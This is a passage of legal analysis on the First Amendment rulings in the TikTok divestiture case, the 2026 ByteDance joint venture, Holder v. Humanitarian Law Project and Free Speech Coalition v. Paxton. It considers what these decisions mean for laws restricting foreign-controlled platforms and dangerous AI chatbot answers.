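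The difference could matter for an AI law. A legislature worried that an American company's model might help an amateur make a biological weapon can ask for *Turner* deference, since it is predicting a harm that nobody has yet observed. It has a weaker claim to the additional respect that courts give to judgments about foreign adversaries, unless the threat involves one. Because the Court relied on both in *TikTok*, the decision does not establish that *Turner* deference alone would have been enough. It probably would have been, given the Chinese laws, the earlier thefts and the employees' accounts, but a government with less evidence could not assume so.

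Neither kind of deference lets the government decide what the First Amendment means. The D.C. Circuit noted that courts defer to the government's evaluation of the facts, but not to its reading of the Constitution. The two are sometimes hard to separate in practice, because whether a milder remedy would work is partly a factual question about security. A court that accepts the government's answer to that question is much closer to upholding the law.

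### Why milder remedies did not save TikTok

The Supreme Court assessed tailoring under *Ward*, which does not require the government to choose the mildest effective rule. The Act directly served the data-collection rationale, because China could not collect data through TikTok once ByteDance lost control of it. The Court also said Congress had imposed only a "conditional ban", since TikTok could return once a qualified divestiture took place.

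That description is accurate but generous to the law. Nobody disputed that ByteDance could not feasibly sell TikTok in time, so users would have lost the app for some period whatever ByteDance did. The condition still limits the burden, because even a late sale would have ended the ban. A permanent ban would have been harder to defend, since it would have continued after a sale had removed the reason for it.

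TikTok and the users who sued proposed several alternatives. The Court rejected them as a group, saying that they ignored the "latitude" the government has in designing content-neutral rules, and did not explain why each would have failed. Most of that explanation comes from Justice Gorsuch's separate opinion and from the D.C. Circuit, which had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and so had to ask whether any less restrictive measure would have worked equally or almost equally well.

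**Disclosure.** Congress could have required TikTok to warn users that China might obtain their data. Gorsuch called more speech the "usual and preferred remedy" under the First Amendment, but pointed out that a warning would not protect the people in a user's contact list, who never see it or agree to anything.

**Limits on data sharing.** Congress could have made it a crime for TikTok to send sensitive data abroad. Gorsuch thought this would do little to deter Chinese agents, who would not fear American penalties. Engineers in China could hide a backdoor in the app's source code, and the software is so large and complex that investigators might never find it. Effective enforcement might also require the US government to monitor the flow of Americans' data, which would raise its own constitutional problems.

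The users suggested a narrower rule that would stop TikTok from collecting locations and contacts. The D.C. Circuit answered that officials were worried about far more than those two types of data and could not reliably monitor compliance. Keeping TikTok off government employees' personal phones would not have been enough either, because the government was also concerned about those employees' relatives and about teenagers who might one day work for it.

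The proposed security agreement was TikTok's most serious alternative, because it addressed the same danger in detail and would have left the app running. TikTok said it and the government disagreed about facts the court needed to resolve, such as whether Oracle could review the source code. The D.C. Circuit held that they disagreed about judgment. Officials accepted that Oracle would review the code but doubted the review would catch everything. They accepted that TikTok would anonymize data but thought someone could get around the anonymization. The agreement's power to shut TikTok down applied only in limited circumstances, so officials could not use it whenever they thought national security required it.

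The distinction between fact and judgment is less clear than the D.C. Circuit suggested. Experts could testify about whether a competent reviewer can find a backdoor in a program of a given size. The government's stronger point was about trust, because an agreement of this kind depends on the honesty of the company that signs it, and testimony about software could not show that ByteDance would refuse an order from Beijing.

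TikTok also argued that Congress could have covered it under the general designation process that applies to other apps. This would have given TikTok more procedural protection but not necessarily more freedom to speak, because the same prohibitions would have followed if the President had designated it.

The Supreme Court's tailoring analysis cites only ordinary free-speech cases, not *Humanitarian Law Project*, so a government can also use it to defend a content-neutral AI law that has nothing to do with foreign adversaries. The D.C. Circuit's analysis is harder to apply to such a law because it repeatedly relied on deference to the political branches on national security.

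### What McCullen adds

The Court used *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) to illustrate the limit of the latitude it gave Congress. In *McCullen*, it struck down a Massachusetts law that kept most people from standing on the sidewalk within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance. The law was content neutral, but the state lost because it had not seriously considered milder measures that had worked in other jurisdictions. Ease of enforcement was not enough to justify a ban on conversation on a public sidewalk.

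The Court said the government had not ignored any proven alternative in TikTok's case. The failed negotiations mattered most on this point, because officials had spent two years considering a detailed plan and could explain why they rejected it. TikTok objected that Congress itself had never considered the plan, but the D.C. Circuit replied that officials had briefed congressional committees several times during the negotiations, and that Congress does not have to compile a record the way an agency does.

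*McCullen* gives companies an argument against some AI laws. Suppose a state bans the release of a type of model, although several other states have controlled the same risk by requiring tests and incident reports. The state would have to explain why it did not try those measures. The argument is weaker when no jurisdiction has regulated the risk before, as will often be true of new technology, because any alternative the company proposes will be unproven.

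### Other apps that collect data

TikTok also argued that the Act was underinclusive, meaning that it left alone much of the problem it was supposed to solve. A Chinese-owned shopping or weather app might collect just as much data and fall outside the Act. TikTok asked why Congress, if it cared about data, regulated only apps that carry speech.

This was a good question, because gaps in a law can show that its stated justification is false. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which concerned violent video games, the Court said that singling out one kind of speaker without a persuasive reason raises doubts about the government's real motive. But a legislature may start with the worst part of a problem. In *TikTok*, the Court said that the government "need not address all aspects of a problem in one fell swoop", and that it had good reason to start with TikTok.

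The D.C. Circuit pointed out that Congress had passed the law on data brokers alongside the Act, and that TikTok had not identified any comparable US platform with equivalent ties to China. The data-broker law answers the suggestion that Congress did nothing else about data, but neither point fully explains why the Act's general process covers only apps on which people share content. That limit fits a worry about propaganda better than a worry about data. The Supreme Court could uphold TikTok's designation without explaining the limit, because Congress had named TikTok directly.

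The Atlantic Council's *TikTok’s new ownership structure doesn’t solve security concerns for Americans* argues that TikTok's data practices are "not uniquely dangerous" compared with the online advertising market, where foreign advertisers can infer sensitive information about the people who see their ads. This is a reasonable criticism of Congress's priorities, but it does not show that the Act was unconstitutional, since a law that closes one route to Americans' data can still serve its purpose while others stay open. Gorsuch similarly conceded that an adversary might replace one lost surveillance app with another.

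### Five orders not to enforce the Act

The government did not enforce the Act after winning. President Trump issued an order delaying enforcement on January 20, 2025, and four more on April 4, June 19, September 16 and September 25, according to *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition* (Tan, Reid and Doe, 2026), a filing in a lawsuit against him. The last order gave TikTok another 120 days. The Act allows a single 90-day extension and requires a certification to Congress for it, which the petitioners say Trump never made.

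The administration also promised companies that they would face no penalties later. In a letter to Apple, the Department of Justice wrote that the company had committed no violation by providing services to TikTok and that the United States was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against it. Such letters became public through a freedom-of-information request. Rozenshtein (2025) criticized them in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, arguing that they rest on a theory that lets a President nullify Congress's powers over foreign affairs whenever those powers are inconvenient.

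The September 25 order also approved the outline of a sale. According to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee, a US joint venture would control TikTok's algorithms, code and content moderation, and Oracle would store sensitive data on US users. The President determined that the sale would be a qualified divestiture once the parties carried it out.

### The joint venture

The deal closed in January 2026. The venture's three managing investors are Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Seals Deal to Operate in the US After Years of Drama* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9 percent. CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* notes that this is just below the 20 percent at which the Act treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary.

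Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, observes that the arrangement looks a lot like the plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. The resemblance is strongest in how the two plans handle data and code:

| | TikTok's 2022 proposal | The 2026 joint venture |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | ByteDance owns the US business | ByteDance owns 19.9 percent, and the three managing investors own 15 percent each |
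| US user data | Oracle stores it, and ByteDance can receive some of it | Oracle stores it, and the venture says ByteDance staff cannot access it directly |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance develops it, and Oracle inspects the code | ByteDance owns it and licenses it to the venture, which retrains it on US data |
| Outside checks | Oracle reviews the code, and the government has a limited shutdown power | Outside cybersecurity experts audit the venture's security program |

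The change in ownership matters because ByteDance's control was the government's main objection in 2022. But the deal must also satisfy the Act's ban on operational relationships, including cooperation on the algorithm. ByteDance licenses the algorithm to the venture, its subsidiaries still handle advertising, marketing and e-commerce, and TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, sits on the venture's board. The license is arguably not "cooperation" if ByteDance hands over the algorithm and then leaves it alone. ByteDance's role in advertising is harder to reconcile with the ban.

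Some supporters of the Act have made similar objections. FDD (2026), a think tank that backed the government in court, wrote that the license probably creates legal liability for the venture. It also wrote that the deal does not rule out backdoors, since the amount of code had stalled earlier audits. Senator Ed Markey had called the Act rushed and shortsighted, but he wrote to the venture's president that "the national security risk is real" and complained that the company had disclosed little about its safeguards (Markey, 2026).

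Tan and Reid, who own shares in TikTok's competitors, and Doe, a pseudonymous former ByteDance employee, are asking a court to declare the deal unlawful. They allege that ByteDance staff, including some in China, help the venture's data scientists search US user data and often receive the results. No court has tested these claims. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, the government has asked the D.C. Circuit to dismiss the suit because the petitioners filed too late and lack standing, meaning a sufficient injury of their own. In July 2026 the court referred that request to the judges who will hear the merits, and the case was still open in November.

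### TikTok on government phones

A separate 2022 law bans TikTok from federal devices. It covers TikTok and any successor "developed or provided by ByteDance Limited or an entity owned by ByteDance Limited". In July 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concluded that the ban no longer applied. The office, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, reasoned that to "own" a company in this law means to hold a controlling stake. In ordinary usage, a person who holds some Meta stock does not own Meta. On August 10, Vought's *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026) withdrew the White House budget office's guidance on the ban and told agencies that TikTok "may be used on government devices".

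The office's reading of "owned" is defensible, and it matches the 20 percent threshold in the later Act. Its treatment of "developed" is less convincing. The office says ByteDance did not develop the current app because the venture is retraining the algorithm, but retraining a program does not change who wrote it. The office also doesn't mention that ByteDance still owns the algorithm.

The Office of Legal Counsel took its facts from a letter by the venture's own general counsel, which described the Oracle storage, the outside audits and the limits on ByteDance's access. Officials had refused to rely on similar promises in 2022. They had better reason to rely on such promises in 2026, since ByteDance no longer controls the company making them, but a letter from the company is still weak evidence that the safeguards work. The office acknowledged that different facts could call its reading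 into question. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, in EPIC's *FedScoop* (2026), called the decision to allow TikTok on government phones "very little benefit for very high risk".

### Whether these events undermine the ruling

Critics of the Act see all this as proof that the danger was never urgent. On the day of the ruling, Techdirt's *SCOTUS* (2025) mocked the Biden administration for persuading the Court that TikTok was dangerous enough to ban and then declining to enforce the ban. After the opinion on federal devices, Mike Masnick noted in a post collected on Techdirt's *tiktok ban* page that ByteDance still holds 19.9 percent and that Americans still use the same app. He concluded that the "entire moral panic" had been baseless.

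The timing partly supports this criticism. The justices hurried to rule before the January 19 deadline, and the government then ignored the deadline for a year. If officials had believed that China was about to exploit TikTok's data, they would probably not have let the app keep collecting it from 170 million people.

But the Court held only that Congress had reasonably inferred a risk from the evidence available in 2024, not that the danger was imminent. A later President's decision not to act on that inference doesn't make it unreasonable. The delays may even have served the Act's purpose. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, an article published by AEI, a conservative think tank, suggested that Trump could decline to enforce the Act while the parties negotiated in good faith, because 90 days was far too short for such a complicated sale. A sale followed, although critics dispute whether it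 complied with the Act. The concern about data also persists in Europe, where Germany and Austria called in November 2026 for European owners to take over TikTok's EU business, citing the Chinese state's access to data (Constantin, 2026, *Germany, Austria want TikTok under EU ownership*). TikTok says the plan has no merit.

The defenders have the better argument about the Act's validity. The critics' evidence concerns what two administrations did, but the question before the Court was whether Congress had a reasonable basis for legislating. We can also learn little from the events about whether the prediction was correct. If China had obtained Americans' data through TikTok in 2025, it would have tried to keep that secret, so the absence of a public scandal is weak evidence that it did not.

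The government's later conduct weakens the case for deferring to the executive more. Courts defer to the executive on security because it is supposed to know more than they do and to act on what it knows. Officials told the courts that only a complete separation from ByteDance would be adequate, but their successors accepted a deal that left ByteDance with the algorithm and part of the business. A company facing a similar claim in future can reasonably ask why a court should believe the government when it says milder measures won't work. Inconsistent conduct by the government is already an issue in the dispute over the Pentagon's designation of the AI developer Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

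## When the security rationale concerns content: covert manipulation and strict scrutiny

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the government may force a sale to stop China from secretly shaping what Americans watch, because concern about data was enough to uphold the Act. With many AI laws, a court could not avoid the question of content in this way. If a chatbot explains to an amateur how to make a virus more contagious, the danger comes from the content of the explanation. A legislature can't justify banning such answers without referring to their content, so judges would probably apply strict scrutiny.

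Governments sometimes win under strict scrutiny. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Act under that standard in December 2024, accepting both the covert-manipulation and data-collection rationales.

### The evidence of manipulation

The D.C. Circuit could not avoid the issue as the Supreme Court later did, because the government had not asked it to uphold the Act on data alone and nobody had identified any part of the Act that only the concern about data explained. Judge Ginsburg, writing for the majority, found it difficult to say which level of scrutiny applied. The Act's wording was neutral, but the government was worried about what Americans might see, and it named Taiwan as a subject on which China might try to influence them. Ginsburg saw reasons to apply intermediate scrutiny, but he assumed that strict scrutiny applied because he thought the Act would survive it.

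The government had less evidence about manipulation than about data. It admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had ever made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. But it said ByteDance and TikTok's global business had censored content in other countries in response to Chinese demands, and it predicted that they would try to comply if China made similar demands in the United States. Ginsburg found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content at China's direction.

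That satisfied the D.C. Circuit, which gave the government's prediction great weight because it concerned national security. This is a lenient way to apply strict scrutiny, which normally requires the government to prove its case. Ginsburg called the conclusion "fact-bound" and stressed that Congress and two presidents had spent years investigating TikTok. A state legislature that passed an AI law after a few hearings, with no foreign adversary involved, could not expect the same deference.

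### Control of the platform and the content of its videos

TikTok said the government was trying to suppress propaganda. Ginsburg replied that the Act concerned who controlled the platform, not what appeared on it. After a sale, Americans could still watch as much Chinese propaganda on TikTok as they liked, but China could no longer secretly decide what to show them. Some members of Congress had made hostile remarks about TikTok's content, but Ginsburg thought the Act's focus on foreign control was better evidence of its purpose.

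Ginsburg also argued that the Act served the values behind the First Amendment. People should decide for themselves which ideas deserve their support, and a government that manipulates public debate interferes with that. The First Amendment would bar the US government from controlling a social media company the way China could control TikTok, so in his view Congress was protecting free speech by ending China's control.

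The first of these arguments is much better than the second. A law that lets any non-adversary owner carry every video is different from a ban on pro-Chinese videos. The problem with the second argument is that the First Amendment restrains the US government, not China's, and a law can violate the amendment even if it serves the values behind it. Congress could not, for example, close a dishonest newspaper merely because doing so would help readers think more clearly.

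Control and content are also harder to separate than Ginsburg suggested. The government cares who runs TikTok's algorithm because of how viewers might react to the videos it selects. It would not have the same concern about Chinese control of a calculator app.

The manipulation rationale made TikTok's proposed alternatives look weaker. A general warning would not tell viewers which videos China had promoted, and Ginsburg thought it naïve to suppose that the US government could respond to manipulation nobody had detected. Officials believed that China could have exerted influence through the platform's commercial features even if Oracle had verified every line of TikTok's code.

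Ginsburg also thought the security agreement TikTok had offered would raise First Amendment questions of its own, which a sale would avoid, because it would give US officials a continuing role in overseeing a major communications platform. The same concern could arise if an AI law let an agency supervise a chatbot's answers from day to day. Officials could use that power against answers they disliked, even if the legislature had created it to prevent attacks.

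### Srinivasan's argument from history

Chief Judge Srinivasan agreed that the Act was constitutional but thought intermediate scrutiny was the right test. One of his reasons was that Congress has limited foreign control of mass communications since the early days of radio:

- In 1912, Congress reserved radio licenses for US citizens and companies.
- In 1927, it barred licenses for any company that had a foreign officer or director, or had one-fifth of its stock in foreign hands.
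- In 1934, it let regulators refuse a license to a company with a foreign-dominated parent. The Navy had warned that foreign-controlled stations could engage in spying and spread "subversive propaganda".

More recently, the Federal Communications Commission has denied or revoked permission for several Chinese-controlled companies to operate transmission lines in the United States, and the D.C. Circuit has upheld such decisions. Srinivasan thought this history mattered because the Supreme Court had counted a long tradition of similar regulation against applying strict scrutiny in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising*, a 2022 case about billboards.

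Worries about propaganda have long been part of the case for limiting foreign ownership, so the history supports the manipulation rationale as well as the data-collection one. But much of that history concerns broadcasting, which the Supreme Court has let Congress regulate more heavily than other media. Srinivasan acknowledged this and pointed to the rules on transmission lines. Those rules are also an imperfect comparison, because a company that carries telephone calls does not choose which ones its customers hear.

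Srinivasan also thought that ByteDance had no First Amendment rights, as Justice Kagan later suggested at oral argument. He relied on a Supreme Court case about a rule that foreign groups had to oppose prostitution to receive US aid. The Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. He reasoned that if Chinese export rules kept TikTok's US company from using the same algorithm after a sale, China would be responsible, and Congress did not have to write its laws to suit China's preferences.

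### Manipulation in any direction

Srinivasan conceded that the manipulation rationale was connected to speech, but argued that it was at most marginally content based, because Congress would object to secret manipulation by China whatever the videos said. For example, China might promote truthful videos about a divisive American issue that had nothing to do with China. It might even promote anti-Chinese videos to create the impression of American hostility and give itself an excuse to act against the United States.

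The best argument for treating the manipulation rationale as neutral is that the harm depends on who is secretly choosing the videos and for what purpose, so banning a list of messages would not address it. The rationale still has some connection to content, since China would be choosing videos for their effect on viewers. But the government could prevent the manipulation without favoring one side of any debate.

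The users who sued relied heavily on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring Americans to notify the post office if they wanted to receive foreign mail that officials considered "communist political propaganda". Srinivasan saw three differences. The Act did not make anyone identify themselves to the government, officials did not classify videos by viewpoint, and people can answer a pamphlet more easily than manipulation they don't know about. After a sale, China could still post its own videos on TikTok, even through disguised accounts.

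*Lamont* would be a much bigger obstacle to a law that banned a foreign chatbot for praising the Chinese government. Such a law would be more like the one in *Lamont* than like the Act, because officials would have to judge the opinions in the chatbot's answers.

### Gorsuch's objection

In his separate opinion, Justice Gorsuch was glad that the Supreme Court had not endorsed the manipulation rationale. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote. Newspapers rarely explain why they put one story on the front page and leave another out, and the First Amendment protects those choices. Gorsuch thought it still protected them if Americans wanted to make them together with a foreign adversary.

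Gorsuch doubted that the Act was content neutral, but he did not think the case depended on the level of scrutiny. He considered preventing an adversary from harvesting personal information about tens of millions of Americans a compelling interest, and he thought the Act was appropriately tailored to it. His reasoning suggests that the Act might have survived strict scrutiny on the data-collection rationale alone, though he did not say so directly and called his views tentative.

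Gorsuch's comparison works better for an American editor than for a foreign government giving secret orders. Readers generally know whose newspaper they are reading, even if they may not know why its editors chose a story. If China secretly directed TikTok's recommendations, viewers would be mistaken about who was choosing the videos. Ginsburg and Srinivasan therefore have the better argument about secret foreign control, although the government had not shown that China had directed recommendations in the United States.

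Suppose an American AI company secretly trains its chatbot to favor one political party. Many people would object, and the chatbot might influence more voters than any newspaper. But the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would not let the government correct the bias, because it depended on a foreign adversary's control. Ginsburg cited *Moody* for the rule that a state may not interfere with private speakers to tilt public debate in the direction it prefers. A law against political bias in American chatbots would conflict with that rule, even if the legislature called the bias "manipulation."

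### The ban on helping terrorist groups

The risk that AI systems will help people carry out attacks raises a different problem, because the government worries about what the user learns. A better precedent here is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on certain kinds of teaching and advice.

The case concerned a federal law that makes it a crime to knowingly provide "material support or resources" to a foreign terrorist organization. The Secretary of State designates these organizations, and a group can challenge its designation in court. Material support includes money, weapons and lodging, but also services, training and expert advice. Congress exempted medicine and religious materials. At the time of the case, an offender faced up to 15 years in prison, or life if someone died as a result.

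The law requires that the supporter know the group is on the list or has engaged in terrorism, but not that the supporter intend to help with terrorism. Congress defined training as teaching that imparts "a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge", and expert advice as advice based on scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge.

Two US citizens and six American organizations challenged the law. They wanted to help the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which sought an independent Kurdish state in Turkey, and the Tamil Tigers, which sought a Tamil state in Sri Lanka. Both groups did political and humanitarian work but had also carried out deadly attacks. The challengers said they wanted to support only the peaceful work. They planned to teach PKK members how to resolve disputes through international law and petition the United Nations for relief, and to advocate politically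 for Kurds and Tamils.

### Why the ban faced a more demanding test

In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project, the government argued that the material-support law regulated conduct and only incidentally affected speech, so the Court should apply intermediate scrutiny, as it had in United States v. O'Brien, the draft-card-burning case. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, disagreed because the law restricted the challengers' speech to the PKK based on its content. It allowed them to share general knowledge with the group but not to teach it a specific skill.

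Roberts compared the case to *Cohen v. California* (1971), in which the state had convicted a man under a general law against disturbing the peace because of an epithet on his jacket. The material-support law also covered much conduct that had nothing to do with speech, but if the government applied it to the challengers' teaching, their offense would consist of communicating something. The Court therefore used "a more demanding standard" than intermediate scrutiny, though Roberts did not call it strict scrutiny.

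This part of the decision makes it hard for a government to defend a ban on dangerous chatbot answers as a mere product-safety rule. If a company breaks the law only when its model explains how to do certain things, the law depends on content in the same way.

### Why the ban survived

Everyone agreed that fighting terrorism was an interest of the highest order. The dispute was over whether the government needed to ban peaceful teaching to serve it. Congress had found that foreign terrorist groups were so tainted by their crimes that any contribution to them would facilitate those crimes, and the Court accepted several reasons for believing this:

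- Help with peaceful activities frees a group's other resources for violence.
- It also makes the group look more legitimate, which helps it recruit members and raise money.
- American help for the PKK would damage relations with Turkey, an ally that was fighting it.

Roberts applied this reasoning to the lessons the challengers had planned. The PKK might use what it learned about international law to open negotiations and gain time to prepare new attacks. If it learned how to seek relief from the United Nations, it might receive money and spend it on weapons. The Court deferred to Congress and to a State Department affidavit, and did not require proof that any of this would happen.

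The law's limits also mattered. It applied only to listed groups, and Americans could still join the PKK, praise it and campaign for its goals, as long as they acted independently. The claims about planned political advocacy failed for a separate reason. The challengers had not explained how closely they would coordinate with the groups.

Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sotomayor. In passages reproduced in the Red Cross teaching case *United States of America, Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, he wrote that the government had offered no convincing evidence that a group could redirect lessons on petitioning the United Nations toward violence, as it could redirect money. He also thought the legitimacy argument had "no natural stopping place", since independent praise can make a group look legitimate too. And the freedom to speak independently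 is of little use to a teacher, who can't organize a class for a group without coordinating with it.

Breyer would have required the government to show that the speakers knew or intended that their help would assist terrorism. He had the better argument on the evidence. He pointed out that the majority's only support for its claim about negotiations was a book the government had never mentioned. The ICRC also asks whether better knowledge of the UN refugee agency's role might have encouraged the PKK to respect a refugee camp that the majority said the group had taken over.

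### Whether the case supports limits on AI assistance

*Humanitarian Law Project* is a closer model than *TikTok* for a law against AI systems that give expert help to attackers. The data-collection rationale in *TikTok* did not depend on the videos' content, so the case offers little guidance on speech that is dangerous because of what it teaches. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Court applied a demanding test and upheld a restriction on speech because of that danger, without proof that the teaching had ever contributed to an attack.

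Legislators could also borrow the distinction between specific skills and general knowledge. A law could, for example, let a chatbot explain how viruses infect cells but bar it from helping a user fix a failed step in producing a dangerous virus. The line would sometimes be hard to draw, but the Court accepted it for the challengers' plans because those plans clearly fell on one side.

The case for restricting AI assistance is stronger in one respect. The challengers wanted to teach peaceful methods, so the Court needed a long chain of inferences to connect their lessons to violence. Instructions for making a weapon contribute to an attack much more directly. Even Breyer would have allowed the government to punish someone who knew their help was significantly likely to advance a group's terrorist aims.

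But the material-support law applied only to help that people knowingly gave to particular foreign groups. A chatbot may answer millions of people, and the company that runs it usually does not know which of them are planning an attack. A bill aimed at dangerous AI capabilities would often restrict answers to everyone, including students and vaccine researchers. Roberts said that the Court was not suggesting that the government could regulate independent speech, even if it benefited terrorist groups, or that Congress could extend the ban to domestic organizations.

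For most AI laws, these differences matter more than the similarities. The decision strongly supports a rule against a company knowingly letting a listed terrorist group use its model for technical advice. The existing law probably forbids this already, since it covers both services and expert advice. The company would still have provided the service even if it argued that a machine gave the advice.

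The decision gives much less support to a rule requiring companies to prevent every user from obtaining certain instructions. The government could easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass-casualty attacks, but it would also have to show that less restrictive measures would not work. A company might propose giving verified researchers access to sensitive answers, or blocking only the most detailed instructions. The government would be more likely to win if its law already included such measures. It would also need evidence that the model gave attackers meaningful help beyond what they could find in a library.

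The government might instead argue that the First Amendment does not protect such instructions at all. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, it briefly compared speech coordinated with terrorists to the words people use to form a criminal conspiracy, but the Court did not consider the argument because the government had not developed it. The argument would be most persuasive against a company that knew a particular user was planning an attack and helped anyway, and much less persuasive against a developer that published a model's weights for anyone to download, since that developer might never learn who was using the model.

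## How later courts and scholars have read the decision

Five months after *TikTok*, the Supreme Court cited the decision in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a case unrelated to China or national security. The justices voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires pornography websites to check their visitors' ages. They applied intermediate scrutiny, as they had in *TikTok*, but for a different reason.

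### Why age checks received intermediate scrutiny

The Texas law applies to commercial websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material that is obscene for minors. Visitors must prove they are adults, using government-issued ID or transaction records. A company that breaks the law can owe up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if minors see the material. At least 21 other states have similar laws.

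The lower courts had disagreed about which test to apply. A trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law because Texas had not shown that it would protect children better than filtering software on their devices. An appeals court applied rational-basis review, the lenient test for laws that do not burden a fundamental right, and lifted the block.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, chose the test in between. He reasoned as follows:

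1. Children have no First Amendment right to see material that is obscene for children, so a state may keep it from them.
2. The power to do that includes the ordinary means of doing it, such as asking for ID.
3. Adults have a right to see the material, but no right to see it without proving their age.
4. Any burden on adults is therefore incidental, like the burden on the man who burned his draft card in protest.

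Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, called this circular. She argued that adults have a right to the material and that Texas makes it harder for them to get because of what it depicts. She noted that the Court had applied strict scrutiny to similar laws in four earlier cases. Thomas replied that those laws had banned material for adults, whereas Texas only asks adults for proof of age. Kagan has the better reading of at least one of the four, a 2000 decision on cable television, because the Court wrote there that content-based burdens must pass the same test as content-based bans.

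Thomas's argument differs from the one in *TikTok*. The Act avoided strict scrutiny because neither its wording nor the data-collection rationale concerned content. The Texas law does depend on content, as Thomas acknowledged, but it avoided strict scrutiny because children have no right to that content. The Harvard Law Review's comment on *Paxton*, *Constitutional Law Leading Case*, predicts that the decision will have limited impact, since no other kind of speech is unprotected for minors but protected for adults.

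A state could use *Paxton* to defend age checks on a chatbot that produces pornography. It would have more trouble defending identity checks for people who ask a chatbot about dangerous viruses, because the First Amendment protects a virology lesson for readers of any age. The state would first have to show that the answers belonged to an unprotected category, such as speech integral to a crime.

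### What Thomas took from *TikTok*

Thomas cited *TikTok* three times. He used it for the wording of the tailoring test, which the Texas law passed even if filtering software might work as well or better. The websites also complained that the law mostly ignores search engines and social media, where children can find pornography too, and he cited *TikTok* to answer that a state need not deal with a whole problem at once. Any legislature defending a content-neutral AI law can rely on both points, even if no foreign adversary is involved, but neither was new in *TikTok*.

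The remaining citation came in Thomas's discussion of two decisions the websites relied on, from 1997 and 2004, in which the Court had ruled against federal laws on online pornography. Thomas wrote that the Court had deliberately decided little in those cases because the technology was so new, and he cited *TikTok* as taking the same approach. A company challenging an AI law could use this reasoning against the government. If judges should read early internet cases narrowly, they should probably do the same with *TikTok*, which the justices decided in a hurry.

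Thomas did not need or use *TikTok*'s treatment of mixed justifications or its deference to predictions about a foreign adversary, the parts that worry its critics most, so *Paxton* neither extends nor limits them. But he described intermediate scrutiny as "deferential but not toothless" and wrote that it helps stop legislatures from disguising censorship as something legitimate. Texas had conceded, for example, that it could not demand an affidavit from a visitor's biological parent as proof of age.

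*Paxton* also makes the choice of test more important. Thomas wrote that strict scrutiny is "fatal in fact absent truly extraordinary circumstances", and that the Court had only once held that a law triggered strict scrutiny under the First Amendment and survived it. That case was *Humanitarian Law Project*, in which Roberts had avoided the term "strict scrutiny". Thomas called the case unusual because the Court had deferred to the executive on national security and foreign affairs. A state that wants to ban certain chatbot answers therefore has a strong incentive to find a justification that does not mention content.

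### Two security claims that failed

In February 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that imposed sanctions on people associated with the International Criminal Court (ICC) and forbade Americans to provide services for the benefit of those sanctioned. Matthew Smith and Akila Radhakrishnan, two US human rights advocates who had been giving the ICC evidence and advice about atrocities, stopped all their work with the ICC, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

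The government said it wanted to shield American and allied personnel from ICC investigations. In July 2025 the Maine judge found that the ban on services probably violated the First Amendment because it failed even intermediate scrutiny, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Smith v. Trump*. The government had not explained how help with cases about Bangladesh, Myanmar or Afghanistan would harm American interests, particularly those involving Israel. Law & Crime reports that the judge also thought it inconsistent for the government to insist it would never target the two advocates while arguing that an order preventing it from doing so would be harmful.

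In *Rona v. Trump* (2025), a New York judge went further and held that the same sanctions regulated speech based on its content and failed strict scrutiny. He granted the plaintiffs a permanent injunction.

Neither case involved personal data or a foreign-owned platform, so the rulings are evidence of how judges treat security claims, not of how they interpret *TikTok*. They do count against the fear that a government can now win merely by mentioning national security. In *TikTok*, the government could connect the restriction to the danger through Chinese law, ByteDance's access to data and China's earlier thefts. In the Maine case, the government named a danger but could not explain how the restriction related to it. A government defending an AI law could have the same problem, since evidence that some models help people design viruses would not justify restricting a model that only writes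 music.

### Can a legislature get lenient review by mentioning data?

Scholars disagree about whether *TikTok* lets legislatures avoid strict scrutiny by adding a data-security rationale to a law that is really about speech. The law professor Eric Goldman thinks it does. In his blog post *Supreme Court Upholds TikTok Ban, and Domestic and Foreign Censors Rejoice* (2025), he calls the ruling a "roadmap" for censors. They can regulate who owns a publisher instead of what it publishes, cite privacy or a speculative security threat, and set a deadline so short that courts have to rush.

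Goldman's worry about privacy is reasonable, since much of the evidence about TikTok's data collection would also apply to an ordinary social media company. He expects supporters of censorship to ignore the Court's statement that its holding was narrow. They may well do so when they draft bills, but judges who review those laws can't ignore it as easily. Goldman concedes that the findings about TikTok would not apply to another app.

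One of his examples is less convincing. He imagines a law that makes a publisher sell its business unless it censors all pro-Republican content, and suggests that the Court might see this as only a rule about ownership. But that publisher could avoid the sale by changing what it prints, an option TikTok did not have.

Goldman's point about timing is stronger. Congress sent challenges to the Act straight to the D.C. Circuit, so no trial court examined the evidence before the justices' hurried review. He thinks this favored the government, because the Court relied more on Congress's findings than it would have after a normal trial. States would find the tactic harder to copy. They can give a law an early start date, but they can't choose which federal court hears a challenge, and a judge can suspend the law while the case continues.

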